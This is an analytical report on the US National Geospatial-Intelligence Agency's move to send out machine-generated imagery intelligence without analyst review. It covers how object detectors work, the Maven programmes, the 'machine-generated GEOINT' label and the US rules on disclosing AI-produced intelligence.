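# Machine-generated intelligence products without analyst review at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

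## How images become intelligence reports

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) turns satellite and aerial images into intelligence for commanders and policymakers. Intelligence drawn from imagery and other data tied to places on Earth is called geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT. Traditionally, a trained analyst studies an image and decides what it shows before NGA sends out a report on it. In June 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the director, said that NGA had begun sending out some products without that step. The effect of skipping it depends on what analysts and their colleagues do with an image and how well a detection model can do the same work.

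### The agency and its readers

NGA reports both to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies that make up the US intelligence community, and to the Defense Department, as a combat support agency. The Defense Department pays its staff. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, a public conversation from before 2025, Whitworth put the workforce at about 16,000 people. Roughly 9,000 worked in northern Virginia, 3,500 in St. Louis, 500 in Denver, and 1,000 to 1,500 with military commands and task forces. A combatant commander, the senior US officer in charge of all forces in a region or for a function such as transport, typically has 80 to 100 NGA people on hand. They can do work for that commander without asking headquarters first.

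NGA has many more readers than employees. In its 2025 capabilities guide, it reports nearly 100,000 customers for its imagery access systems across the Defense Department, the intelligence community and allied governments. Its readers include White House officials following a missile programme and planners choosing targets. Ship crews and aircrews also depend on its charts, and disaster agencies ask it for damage maps.

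Whitworth sums up the mission as targeting, warning and safety of navigation. Targeting involves the gravest kind of judgement NGA makes, which the military calls positive identification. The agency tells a commander, with a stated level of confidence, that an object on the ground is military rather than civilian. A mistake can kill civilians, whereas a wrong count of railcars may do very little harm. By Whitworth's account, NGA makes more of these identifications than almost any other US agency.

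### From request to report

Suppose a command wants to know whether fighter aircraft have arrived at a foreign airfield. Its staff file a request in NGA's requirements system, a step called tasking. A simplified version of the system for units in the field cut filing time from 60 minutes to five, according to Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. Collection managers then weigh the request against other priorities and pick a sensor. This is the first point at which a person can stop an error. A manager may notice that the coordinates point to the wrong airfield, or that clouds will block an ordinary camera's view this week and the job needs radar.

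A government or commercial satellite then takes the picture. The National Reconnaissance Office, a separate agency, buys the commercial images on NGA's behalf. NGA's operations center works around the clock, evaluating new material as it arrives and deciding what needs action. Staff there can set aside an image that is spoiled or off target and ask for another satellite pass.

Exploitation is working out what the image shows. The analyst finds shapes on the parking apron, measures them, and compares them with reference pictures of known aircraft and with older images of the same airfield. If the shapes look odd, a radar image from the same night may show whether they are metal or painted plywood. An analyst who has watched this airfield for ten years also knows that the two jets at the north end have not moved since they lost their engines. Analysts catch and make more errors at this step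 than at any other, because every later step depends on their judgment here.

A second analyst, usually a more experienced one, then checks the draft against the same image and can disagree with it. Next, a releasing officer approves the wording and classification and decides who may read the product, including foreign partners. This officer seldom re-examines the image but can still catch a sentence that claims more than the image supports. In the last step, dissemination, NGA sends the finished product to its readers. After that, NGA can correct a mistake but can't keep it from reaching them, though NGA staff at the command may question a report before a commander acts on it.

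NGA's guide describes the requests, the collection and the operations center, but not the second look or release. The description of those two steps is therefore based on ordinary practice in intelligence production, and NGA's own rules may differ by product and urgency.

### How an object detector works

The same detection software can search new images and point the analyst to places worth a look, or its output can be passed on without analyst review.

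In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Whitworth describes a process that runs from labels to a model to detections. People first draw boxes around objects in a large number of images and name what each box holds, such as a fighter, a fuel truck or a patrol boat. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until the boxes it produces match the ones people drew. Human expertise enters the model through these labels. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that some of the people whose knowledge NGA wants to pass on in this way have been identifying objects for thirty or forty years. A news item on NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page describes plans for a labelling effort worth more than $700 million.

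Running the trained model on a new image is called inference. It produces detections, which are predictions that an object of a given type is at a given place in the image. Each detection has a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the detection is more likely to be right. The score can be read as the probability that the detection is right only if somebody has checked the scores against real outcomes and adjusted them. A person has to choose a threshold, and the software drops every detection that scores below it.

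If the airfield in the earlier example has 20 aircraft, the model might report 24 at a threshold of 0.5. Eighteen of these are real and six are false alarms, perhaps sheds or shadows. The model misses two real aircraft. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, here 18 out of 24, or 75 percent. Recall is the share of real objects that the model reports, here 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. At a threshold of 0.8, the model reports 15 aircraft, of which 14 are real. Precision rises to 93 percent, but recall falls to 70 percent because the model now misses six of the 20 aircraft.

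No threshold removes both kinds of error, and the right threshold depends on the use. Someone watching for a surprise attack will accept false alarms to avoid a miss, while someone choosing what to bomb should accept misses to avoid a false alarm. False alarms are also easier for a person to find than misses. An analyst who checks each of the 24 boxes will find the six false alarms, but would have to search the whole image to find the two missed aircraft, which is the work the detector was meant to save.

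Computer vision is harder with satellite images than in the uses most people have encountered. Whitworth pointed out that at an airport gate, a face fills about 80 percent of the camera's view and the person is cooperating. NGA looks for things that take up about 0.00002 percent of the image, and often someone is trying to hide them. That is one part in five million, or 20 square metres in an image covering ten kilometres by ten, about the footprint of a truck. Whitworth said he had deliberately made the percentage imprecise.

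Some of the machine-made detections NGA uses come from outside the agency. Maxar, a satellite imaging company, won an NGA contract to supply detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars within hours of taking the picture, according to *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025).

### The two Mavens

Most public discussion of these models uses the name "Maven", which refers to two different things. NGA Maven is the agency's programme of computer-vision models, which find and classify objects in imagery and video. The Maven Smart System is command software built by Palantir that shows detections on a map with many other kinds of data and lets a user go from a detection to a choice of weapon. NGA Maven supplies detections to the Maven Smart System and to other military tools.

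Officials have not always distinguished NGA Maven from Palantir's Maven Smart System. When an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Whitworth whether Maven was the computer-vision product, he answered that it was a graphical user interface, which fits Palantir's software much better than NGA's models. In his 2025 keynote, he said NGA Maven had 20,000 active users. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports more than 20,000 users for the same month, but for the Maven Smart System.

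Both grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 under its intelligence office to identify objects in drone video. Google was an early contractor but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. In 2022 the Pentagon decided to divide the work. According to CSIS, its central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), paid for the Maven Smart System licences and managed the system's text functions, while NGA took the geospatial work, including the production of computer-vision models. NGA dates its takeover to January 2023, which is probably when the decision took effect. At NGA the programme also became a program of record, meaning it has its own line in the defence budget.

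On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made the Maven Smart System (MSS) a program of record in its own right. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes the memo as ordering the transfer of "MSS system administration, oversight, support activities, and related responsibilities" from NGA to a CDAO program office. Some accounts say the memo moved all of Project Maven to the CDAO, but DefenseScoop is the best source because its reporter had the document. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that, as the memo was written, nothing would in theory change for NGA's Maven, though she meant to check. CSIS reads the order the same way.

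The memo moved the Palantir software but not the models. The two are easy to confuse because the 2022 division was never complete. NGA still handled some of the Maven Smart System's administration and served as its authorizing official, the person who accepts the security risk of running a system. Feinberg gave that job to the Pentagon's research and engineering office and told officials to shift the Palantir contracts to an existing Army agreement. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the end of September 2026 as the deadline for the whole transfer.

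Later evidence about the models supports the same conclusion. In April 2026 NGA's new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, described Maven's computer vision to Congress as a tool of NGA's own analysts. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, written after that spring's air war against Iran, refers to a separate offshoot of Maven that NGA runs. In June, NGA's website still listed Maven as an active programme. It also listed ASPEN, a five-year effort begun in May 2023 to modernise how analysts produce reports, including with software for automated reporting.

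According to CSIS, human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels that models attach in the Maven Smart System. A detection can therefore leave NGA without any NGA analyst having looked at it and still be checked by the person who receives it, who has a different job and perhaps much less training in reading imagery.

### Why NGA wants the machines

NGA argues for using AI mainly on the grounds of data volume. Bredenkamp (2026) told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the amount of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, and she called AI tools to process it a national security imperative. In a May 2025 keynote, Whitworth gave the most recent public figure for the machines' own output, "millions of detects we get a day", and said that NGA stored more than 290 petabytes with its cloud provider.

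Maxar's chief technology officer estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from the company's satellites, according to CSIS. At 250 working days a year, human review of Maxar's images alone would take more than 20,000 analysts, which is more than NGA's entire staff.

Data volume is a weaker argument for dropping the check on each detection. Checking a million detections would take about 350 eight-hour shifts at ten seconds each, or about 2,100 at a minute each. Those are large numbers for an agency of 16,000, but the number of detections that need checking depends on the threshold and on what commanders have asked for, and it need not grow as fast as the data. Machine help also makes the analysts faster. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that Whitworth credits computer vision for analysts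 having sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year. If the data triples by 2032, it will grow roughly 20 percent a year from 2026, so analysts with detectors would be catching up if gains like that one continued. But the analysts start far behind, and the gains may well not continue, since the first year with a new tool tends to bring the largest one.

Officials have two other reasons. One is that people are unreliable at watching screens. "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things," said Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, in a demonstration that DefenseScoop reported. He was explaining why Project Maven began, and the remedy at that stage was software that told people where to look. The other reason is time, which bears much more directly on the analyst's check, because a missile launcher that has left its hiding place may be gone again before a second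 analyst has opened the image. Whitworth said that during an exercise one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. In Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (May 2026), Bredenkamp described the tempo that NGA once kept for crises as its new normal.

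## What the agency announced, and which products it meant

On 3 June 2025, Whitworth said that NGA was already acting on these arguments and sending out products that no person had handled. Three months later, Michael Hirsh reported in Politico Magazine that Whitworth was promising such products for the following summer. NGA has not publicly named any of them. Working out what he meant requires closely comparing his statements with the work that NGA says it has automated.

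### What Whitworth said in 2025

On 21 May 2025, Whitworth gave his keynote at the GEOINT Symposium, the field's annual conference, in St. Louis. He called 2025 the "Year of AI" for NGA and said the agency had entered an "unchained phase". Much of the speech listed work that software had made faster, from maps of Latin America to messages for ships. He also said that NGA was starting to train the best industry models on "the corpus of NGA reporting", meaning its written reports. He did not mention a label or say that any product went out without an analyst. The closest he came was saying that NGA wanted "to let the computers do their thing" so that people could be better at theirs.

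Thirteen days later Whitworth went much further at the AI+ Expo, a conference in Washington. The main public record is Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, published on 5 June. He said NGA had adopted a template that goes around every AI-generated product and carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT". "No human hands actually participate in that particular template and that particular dissemination," he said. The template shows readers that the product "has not been touched by human hands" and is "100 percent machine-generated". He wanted combatant commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask questions and understand the risk. He also suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 members of the US intelligence community to use such a label routinely.

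Whitworth used the present tense throughout to describe products that were already reaching senior readers. He was less exact about what the machine had done. He said that no human hands touched the template or the dissemination, which is a smaller claim than saying that none touched any part of the product. The label also distinguishes machine dissemination from machine exploitation. Some labelled products may therefore contain an analyst's reading of the image.

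The June 2026 date comes from Hirsh's article *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, published on 2 September 2025. According to a published summary of the article, Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin to transmit "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence to combatant commanders, using large language models. A large language model is software that learns from a very large body of text and can then write its own, as a chatbot does. According to the summary, the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton is responsible for that phase of the work. Only the words "100 percent machine-generated" are quoted in the summary. The date, the technology and the word "begin" are paraphrased, so they are weak evidence for accusing anyone of contradicting himself.

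Whitworth spoke publicly about AI again about two weeks later, at the Intelligence and National Security Summit on 18 and 19 September. According to *Terabytes From Space* (2025), a report by AFCEA, one of the event's two hosts, he focused on standards. He said somebody had to take responsibility for them so that "we don't have something get into" a combatant command. He did not specify the "something", but he evidently meant models that nobody had properly tested. He also did not want the checks to become a process "where everyone sits and waits". The report does not mention June 2026. Bredenkamp replaced Whitworth in November, seven months before that date.

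### Present products and a future start

If commanders were already receiving products in June 2025 that no human had touched, it is odd to promise that they would start receiving them in June 2026. Whitworth was most likely talking about two kinds of product.

Computer vision can feed an unattended report without a language model. A program inserts the object type, place and time of a detection into a fixed template, producing something like "18 fighter aircraft, north apron, 0640". Whitworth had described output of this general sort a year earlier in the *Whitworth transcript* (2024), where he said that computer vision "does detections and then sometimes renders automatic findings and text" and that NGA had used it for decades. He did not explain how the software produced the text.

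A language model could do much more of the job. Given the same detections and a file of older reports on the airfield, it could write a paragraph on what had changed there and what the change might mean. In a spring 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief, Whitworth mentioned at least three NGA tests of multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, such as images and text. The models were meant to "translate a computer vision solution" into text, and he called NGA Maven one of the best test cases. He said that "one year from now" he would be talking about what multimodal models had done for readiness.

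A year from that interview is spring 2026, close to the date in Hirsh's article. The keynote remark about training industry models on NGA's reports also fits, since a model needs examples of NGA's writing to imitate it. On this reading, NGA was sending out machine detections in mid-2025, perhaps with stock sentences attached, and planned to add reports written by a language model a year later. Whitworth never distinguished between these two kinds of product in his published remarks, so this is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

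The promise might instead have been about scale, with a few labelled products in 2025 and regular delivery to every command in 2026. Or a reporter or later summariser could have mistakenly turned an account of June 2025 into a forecast for June 2026, since the June remarks and the September report share a phrase and a month. The details about language models and Booz Allen make this less likely, because they are not in the Breaking Defense report and Hirsh evidently had another source for them.

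It is also unclear which Maven Whitworth had in mind. Defense One (2026) described a chatbot from Anthropic, an AI company, as part of the Maven Smart System in March 2026, so language models had reached that software. The difference between that software and NGA's own Maven affects what counts as delivery. If an officer at a command asks the chatbot to summarise the week's activity at a port, the officer gets machine-written intelligence that no analyst has read, but NGA has not issued it and may not know it exists. As NGA's director, Whitworth was more likely promising something that his own agency would send.

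### Which products carry the label

Neither Whitworth nor NGA has publicly named a product line, region or type of object that the label applies to. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the agency could not release an image of the template or the full text of its disclosures. People without access to the classified networks cannot tell whether the label usually surrounds a count of aircraft, a map or an image with boxes drawn on it.

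Whitworth hinted at what should not go out unchecked. Speaking at the AI+ Expo about the need for "AI humility", he said that in "a situation like targeting, like warning, like the safety of navigation" a model may have to accept "that a human needs to double check". This is a weak exclusion, because he said "may" and did not describe a rule or say who would apply it. It is also very broad, since those three tasks make up NGA's entire mission. If NGA kept a human check on all three, it would have little left to send without one, and hardly anything that a president would need a label to interpret.

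One way to reconcile the two remarks is to distinguish a product from its use. A weekly count of railcars at a depot is background information until the number doubles, when it becomes a warning. A ship's position is routine information for a fisheries patrol, but a submarine could use it for targeting. NGA could send out the count or the position without review and expect somebody to check it before anyone treated it as an alarm or a target. That would be consistent with what Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations: that Maven had made target discovery faster while taking care "to never ignore the role of the human", and that autonomy was not the American way of war for offensive operations. However, the check would depend on the reader noticing that the use had changed.

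Detections themselves are the strongest candidate for the label. On its website, NGA says Maven already produces large volumes of them "for warfighter requirements across multiple operational locations". Millions arrive each day, so NGA's analysts are unlikely to look at each one before a command sees it. The main reason for doubt is that Whitworth described a template that "goes around" every product, which sounds more like a page border than a tag on a stream of data. A small image with a box on it and a line of text underneath would fit both descriptions.

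NGA also has a system called GAMBLER, the GEOINT AI/ML Light-Edge Resilient System, which creates unclassified detections in the field, far from the agency's own analysts. It sends them over tactical radios to handheld devices, for everyone from a brigade commander down to the members of a platoon. According to the May keynote, NGA can train a new model for a unit's particular need in hours or days, which used to take months. The agency has tried GAMBLER with Army and Marine units in exercises from Germany to the Philippines. A platoon using GAMBLER may well act on a detection that nobody at NGA has seen. Whitworth did not say whether anybody else reviews the detections first, and he did not connect GAMBLER with the label.

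Maps are the automated product with the most detailed public figures. Whitworth said in the keynote that NGA's Office of Geography had produced 7,500 new maps, covering all of Latin America, within eight weeks of learning of the requirement. The maps supported the administration's effort on the southern border. He said new automation tools could deliver "a safe, usable, and readable map" in 20 minutes. Under the previous process, one map took about two months, and the full set would have taken seven and a half years.

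The two figures for the old process agree only if NGA could work on about 170 maps at once, because 7,500 maps at two months each add up to 1,250 years of work. At 20 minutes each, the maps take 2,500 hours under the new process, which eight or nine workstations could complete in seven and a half weeks of ordinary working days. Another eight or nine cartographers could have spent 20 minutes checking each map in the same period, so the speed is no evidence that people stopped checking. Whitworth credited a "speedy team" in St. Louis, and according to an NGA account of another of his talks, the office's analysts had generated 60 years of products in a single year.

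The map tools of 2025 probably did not interpret new images either, but assembled maps from geographic data that NGA already held. Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NGA asked industry for a system that could automatically extract buildings, roads and terrain features from imagery and scanned maps. The request was for another programme, which is building a digital model of the Earth's surface, but NGA would have had less reason to make it if it had already automated this step well. If the 2025 tools did use existing data, a "machine-generated" label on one of their maps would mean something quite different from the same label on a count of missile launchers.

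People also remain involved in the maritime messages. S-MAPS (Source Maritime Automated Processing System) cut the time for processing messages and preparing broadcasts by about 65 percent, and NGA's Maritime Safety Office now categorises 1,100 automated messages a day with 35 percent fewer data-entry errors. Whitworth also credited S-MAPS with a shorter learning curve for analysts, which implies that analysts still use it. A related tool called A2SoN collects information about ports from imagery, notices and websites, and shortens data preparation by 90 percent. Its full name, Analyst Assisted Safety of Navigation, suggests that analysts take part in that work too.

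Messages to ships clearly concern safety of navigation, where Whitworth thought a human double check might be necessary. The maps may too, since in the same keynote he listed topographic data, alongside hydrographic and aeronautical data, in a project with Bahrain to improve safety of navigation. He did not link the maps or the messages to the label, and the case that it covers either is weaker than the case that it covers detections.

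### What the contractors do

Palantir is the prime software integrator for the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS, but the published summary of Hirsh's September article attributes the language-model phase to Booz Allen. This makes it somewhat more likely that the phase was part of NGA's side of Maven, although Booz Allen could have been working inside Palantir's software. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that Maven had one big prime contractor, which his interviewer had just identified as Palantir, and 12 subcontractors.

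The scope of Booz Allen's work is also unclear. An integrator would normally connect someone else's model to a customer's data and get the system running on the customer's networks. Whitworth's phrase "the best industry models" suggests the same arrangement, with AI companies supplying the language models. A single report could then depend on an AI company's model, Booz Allen's integration, Palantir's display and NGA's own detections. When the interviewer asked whether contractors had to follow the government's rules on AI, Whitworth answered that somebody in government still decides whether a product is acceptable, and he pointed to certification and accreditation.

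Palantir also won a $28 million contract, which Whitworth announced at the end of his May keynote, to expand NGA analysts' access to the Maven Smart System and help modernise their work. The analysts are the users in that description, so the contract is poor evidence of a plan to take them out of the process.

NGA was planning further contracts when the promised date arrived. Its *Industry Release* (2026), a notice for an industry event on 10 July, lists GRAND CANYON, a contract to develop, test and field AI models and tools and provide operational support. It follows an earlier contract, so companies were already doing such work. NGA expected to invite bids between July and September 2026. The notice also lists HATTERAS, which would create a pool of companies to write custom applications for AI tools on the platforms where analysts combine different kinds of intelligence. Neither description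 mentions reports that go out without an analyst.

### Whether the promised reports arrived in June 2026

In public statements in the months around June 2026, NGA's leaders did not say whether the agency had met, missed or dropped the date. They often spoke about AI in that period, and always described a role for an analyst.

On 16 April, Bredenkamp told Congress that analysts use computer vision from programmes such as Maven to "rapidly triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence" (Bredenkamp, 2026, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*). She described analysts doing all three tasks, including the two that NGA's label can attribute to a machine. On 3 May the agency's deputy director, Markham, described AI that would cut the time for some work from hours to minutes and put the information "in the hands of analysts", who would pass it quickly to decision makers (ISS Tracker, *NGA pushes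 AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*).

Bredenkamp came closer to the subject on 6 May, in her first major speech as director, at the 2026 GEOINT Symposium. According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), she said that AI "does not replace human judgment" and that humans would remain in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". This need not be a retreat from Whitworth's announcement, because it still allows products with no analyst for less important decisions. She did not say which decisions those were, and Whitworth's remark about double checks had left this unclear too.

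In the same speech she said that an AI framework for the agency would be available "very soon". It was to cover how NGA uses AI across the whole intelligence cycle and how it governs that use. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, discussed the framework on 16 June at a conference near Washington, and MeriTalk still called it forthcoming. If NGA did begin sending out reports written by a language model that month, it probably did so before publishing the framework.

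Baker also explained how an analyst works with a new image. Computer vision runs first and helps to show which images deserve attention, and then the analyst uses "my human expertise" to pinpoint what the image means. NGA had used this assisted process for years. His talk covered many aspects of AI at the agency, including budgeting and long-term planning. Defense One's *Want to join NGA?* (2026) adds that he discussed AI training for every employee and the AI agent he uses himself. He had an obvious opportunity to mention fully automatic reports to commanders, in the month Whitworth had reportedly promised them, but neither outlet reports that he did.

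This silence is hard to interpret. NGA officials like to give figures for faster work, and Whitworth was willing to announce the label at an unclassified event, so a large and successful launch would probably have left some public trace. But the reports would circulate on classified networks, and a new director has no duty to report on her predecessor's forecasts, particularly when his exact words are uncertain.

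It is unclear from later coverage whether NGA still issues the 2025 products. In 2026 the trade publication ExecutiveGov treated the June 2025 label as established and said that NGA had since set new AI standards, but it may have been relying on the same Breaking Defense article. The only first-hand public evidence that the labelled products exist is still Whitworth's remarks at the AI+ Expo and the few details that the NGA spokesperson gave Breaking Defense afterwards.

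## What "not touched by human hands" means

No NGA product could literally meet Whitworth's description, because people choose which places the satellites photograph and draw the boxes used to train the models. He evidently meant something narrower, and the label's wording beyond "machine-generated GEOINT" gives some idea of what.

### The label and its matrix

According to Breaking Defense, the label uses what Whitworth called a matrix to separate machine exploitation from machine dissemination. A commander could use it to see whether software only sent a product, such as an analyst's report, or also produced it, such as an aircraft count. The reporter compared the label to the nutritional information on a food packet rather than a general health warning.

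Software fills in the matrix. An NGA spokesperson said that the disclosures are "auto-generated based on included information" and let readers quickly understand what machines did. Most likely each product carries a record of its processing steps, and the software builds the label from that record. If so, an error in the record would make the label wrong. For example, if an analyst only glances at a file and the system logs that as human exploitation, an unchecked count would reach the commander marked as an analyst's work. The spokesperson did not say whether anyone checks the labels.

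Whitworth meant the label to prompt questions from its senior readers. That works much better for a president, whose staff can call NGA and have an analyst look at the image, than for a platoon leader, who may have nobody to ask and no time to wait for an answer.

Since NGA declined to publish the template or the full text of the disclosures, outsiders don't know whether the label includes a confidence score, the model's tested error rate or an explanation of its terms. Readers also can't tell from the term "machine-generated" whether an analyst checked the product afterwards. "No analyst has reviewed this" would be a clearer warning.

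### Degrees of human involvement

Whitworth's phrase is about touching, but the accuracy of a product depends on whether anyone reviewed it. A person reviews an item by comparing it with the image or text behind it, with the power to correct it or hold it back. An agency can organise this in several ways:

- **Per-item review:** a person checks each detection or report before it goes out.
- **Exception review:** a rule picks out some items for a person to check, such as detections with low scores or near a hospital, and the rest go straight to readers.
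- **Sampling audit:** people check a random share of products, usually after sending them, to estimate the error rate of all of them.
- **None:** nobody at the agency checks any of the output.

NGA could choose differently for exploitation and for dissemination, as the airfield example shows.

| Human involvement | Exploitation | Dissemination |
|---|---|---|
| Per-item review | An analyst compares every aircraft count with its image | An officer approves every report, its classification and its readers |
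| Exception review | An analyst sees only the low-scoring or sensitive detections | An officer sees only the reports that a rule holds back, such as those for foreign partners |
| Sampling audit | Analysts check a random share of the counts | Staff check a random share of sent reports for wrong markings or readers |
| None | Nobody compares any count with its image | Software sends every report under fixed rules |

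These arrangements protect the reader to very different extents. Exception review works only if the rule picks out the right items, so a detector's high-confidence errors will get past it. A sampling audit may lead NGA to fix or withdraw a bad model, but usually too late for the commander who already has the bad count. NGA could truthfully label an individual product "not touched by human hands" under exception review, a sampling audit or no review at all. Whitworth did not say which of these NGA uses. Accreditation, NGA's approval of a model before use, could accompany any of them, because it applies to the model as a whole and not to the count in a particular report.

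A product can also pass through human hands without being reviewed. If a model counts the aircraft in an image and a releasing officer approves the report's wording and classification without opening the image, nobody has checked the count. Conversely, a report that an analyst wrote and software sent could carry the label, although for most readers the risk is close to that of a traditional report.

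### Four hard cases

If an analyst chose the airfield to watch and software did everything afterwards, the resulting aircraft count is unreviewed. The analyst's choice still has some value. A detector looking for fighters will usually have better precision at a known fighter base than across a whole country, because more of the things there that look like fighters are fighters. But the analyst made that choice before the image existed, so they couldn't have noticed if the model counted two decoys.

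A product is still unreviewed if the only analysts involved were those who labelled the model's training images. Whitworth described experienced staff as "coaches and mentors" to the models, and their knowledge affects every detection. But they were looking at other images, perhaps years earlier and in better weather, and if their work counted as review, almost every detection would count as reviewed. A model trained on expert labels probably makes fewer mistakes than one trained on careless labels.

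A language model's summary of analysts' reports is harder to classify. Analysts have reviewed the underlying facts, but nobody has reviewed the summary. The model could leave out "possible" or attach last month's count to this week's date, even if every original report is correct. The matrix, as Whitworth described it, doesn't obviously cover this case. An analyst did the exploitation and a machine did the dissemination, so a label with only those two entries could be accurate without showing that a machine wrote every sentence. NGA may have added an entry for drafting, and it would need one if it sends out the language-model reports that Whitworth reportedly promised for June 2026.

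In the last case, the commander's staff look at the image before acting. NGA sent the product unreviewed, and the staff's check makes it reviewed only for that use. How much this helps depends on whether the staff have the image, the training and a few minutes to check it. Like NGA's own analysts, they will catch false alarms more easily than misses. Other commands that received the same product benefit only if the staff report any mistake they find to NGA and NGA issues a correction. Who is responsible for an error the staff overlooked is a separate question.

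### The rules on analysis and sources

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common rules for the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty and separate information from judgement. The standards apply to pictures as well as text, so a count shown on an annotated image would still have to meet them.

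A bare label would not meet these standards if they apply to the product, because knowing that a machine made a count doesn't tell the reader how likely the count is to be wrong. The directive defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. In the airfield example, 75 percent of reported aircraft were real at the lower threshold and 93 percent at the higher one, so any one aircraft would be "likely" real in the first report and "very likely" real in the second. The name of the detector's confidence score is misleading because, in the directive, an analyst's confidence refers to the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, whereas a detector can give a score of 0.9 to a convincing decoy.

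NGA could argue that the standards don't apply to a machine's count, because a detection is information, like a radar reading, and analysis begins when somebody explains what it means. That is reasonable for "object, 12 metres long, at these coordinates". It is less convincing for "fighter aircraft", which is already a conclusion about what the object is, and very weak for a paragraph about what the aircraft's arrival might mean.

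ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, Intelligence Community Directive 206, is narrower. It covers types of product that agencies have put on a central list and that rely mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. Those products need endnotes that let a reader find each source, and descriptions of the sources, which can include their age and the chance that an adversary is using deception. The rules probably don't cover a count taken directly from a satellite image, but they could well cover a machine-written summary of older reports if NGA put that type of product on the list. In an emergency, an agency can send a listed product without the sourcing but must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days.

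Under the sourcing directive's definitions, a disseminated analytic product is one that the agency has "reviewed or validated". Read strictly, this means the sourcing rules don't apply to a report that nobody reviewed. NGA could reply that validating the model validates everything it produces. That would bring such reports under the rules, but it would also treat approving a model as equivalent to checking a report. ODNI wrote the directive in 2015 and may not have considered the question.

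Federal News Network reported that an ODNI standard signed in December 2024 sets out how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated material, including the output of classification models and generative AI. The standard covers public and commercial information, so it might apply to detections that NGA buys from Maxar when an analyst cites them. It is unlikely to apply to detections that NGA's own models make from government imagery.

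None of these rules requires a person to check each item before it goes out. The analytic standards require every agency to run a programme that evaluates its products, but that programme can examine a selection of them after readers have received them.

### The ban on unlabelled AI reports

Whitworth presented the label as new for an intelligence agency, but the government had already required something similar. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, issued in October 2024 under President Biden, barred agencies from producing and sending out reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without warnings that let readers recognise them as such. An agency could send out these reports without any human review as long as it gave the warning.

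Under a separate provision, using AI as the only means of both producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis was presumed to be "high impact". From late April 2025, an agency doing this had to complete a risk assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against overreliance on the output and arrange "appropriate" human oversight. Whitworth spoke six weeks later. If the products he described were finished analysis, NGA should by then have met these requirements or obtained a waiver.

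NGA could have avoided the presumption fairly easily. A stream of detections may count as raw data instead of finished analysis. And if an officer approved each report, even without opening the image, AI would no longer be the only means of dissemination. But the framework also had a broader test, which covered any AI output that serves as a principal basis for a decision with significant risks, and a target list would be hard to exclude from that. Its strictest relevant rule let agencies use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff, so a warning label alone was not enough.

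The summary of analysts' reports is again hard to classify, because a machine wrote all of its text but its facts come from people. An agency could argue that it isn't based "solely" on AI outputs and needs no warning. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, signed by the intelligence director in January 2025, covers the case better. It requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. This requirement is broader than the framework's ban, but it has exceptions for operational needs, security, and the protection of sources and methods. Most work that goes to a military command could probably qualify for one of them.

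The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June 2026, rescinds the Biden memorandum on national security AI "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but the framework was the companion document that carried out part of the Biden memorandum, so it is hard to see what else the phrase would mean. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the old memorandum as a burden on AI adoption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, reads the change the same way. EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has no comparable list of prohibited and high-impact uses.

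The ban on unlabelled AI reports therefore applied when Whitworth announced the label, and lapsed in the month fully machine-generated intelligence was reportedly due to begin. The new White House memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a replacement policy on AI in national security systems. The memorandum calls for accountability, testing and compliance with the law but not for a warning to readers, though the replacement policy could include one.

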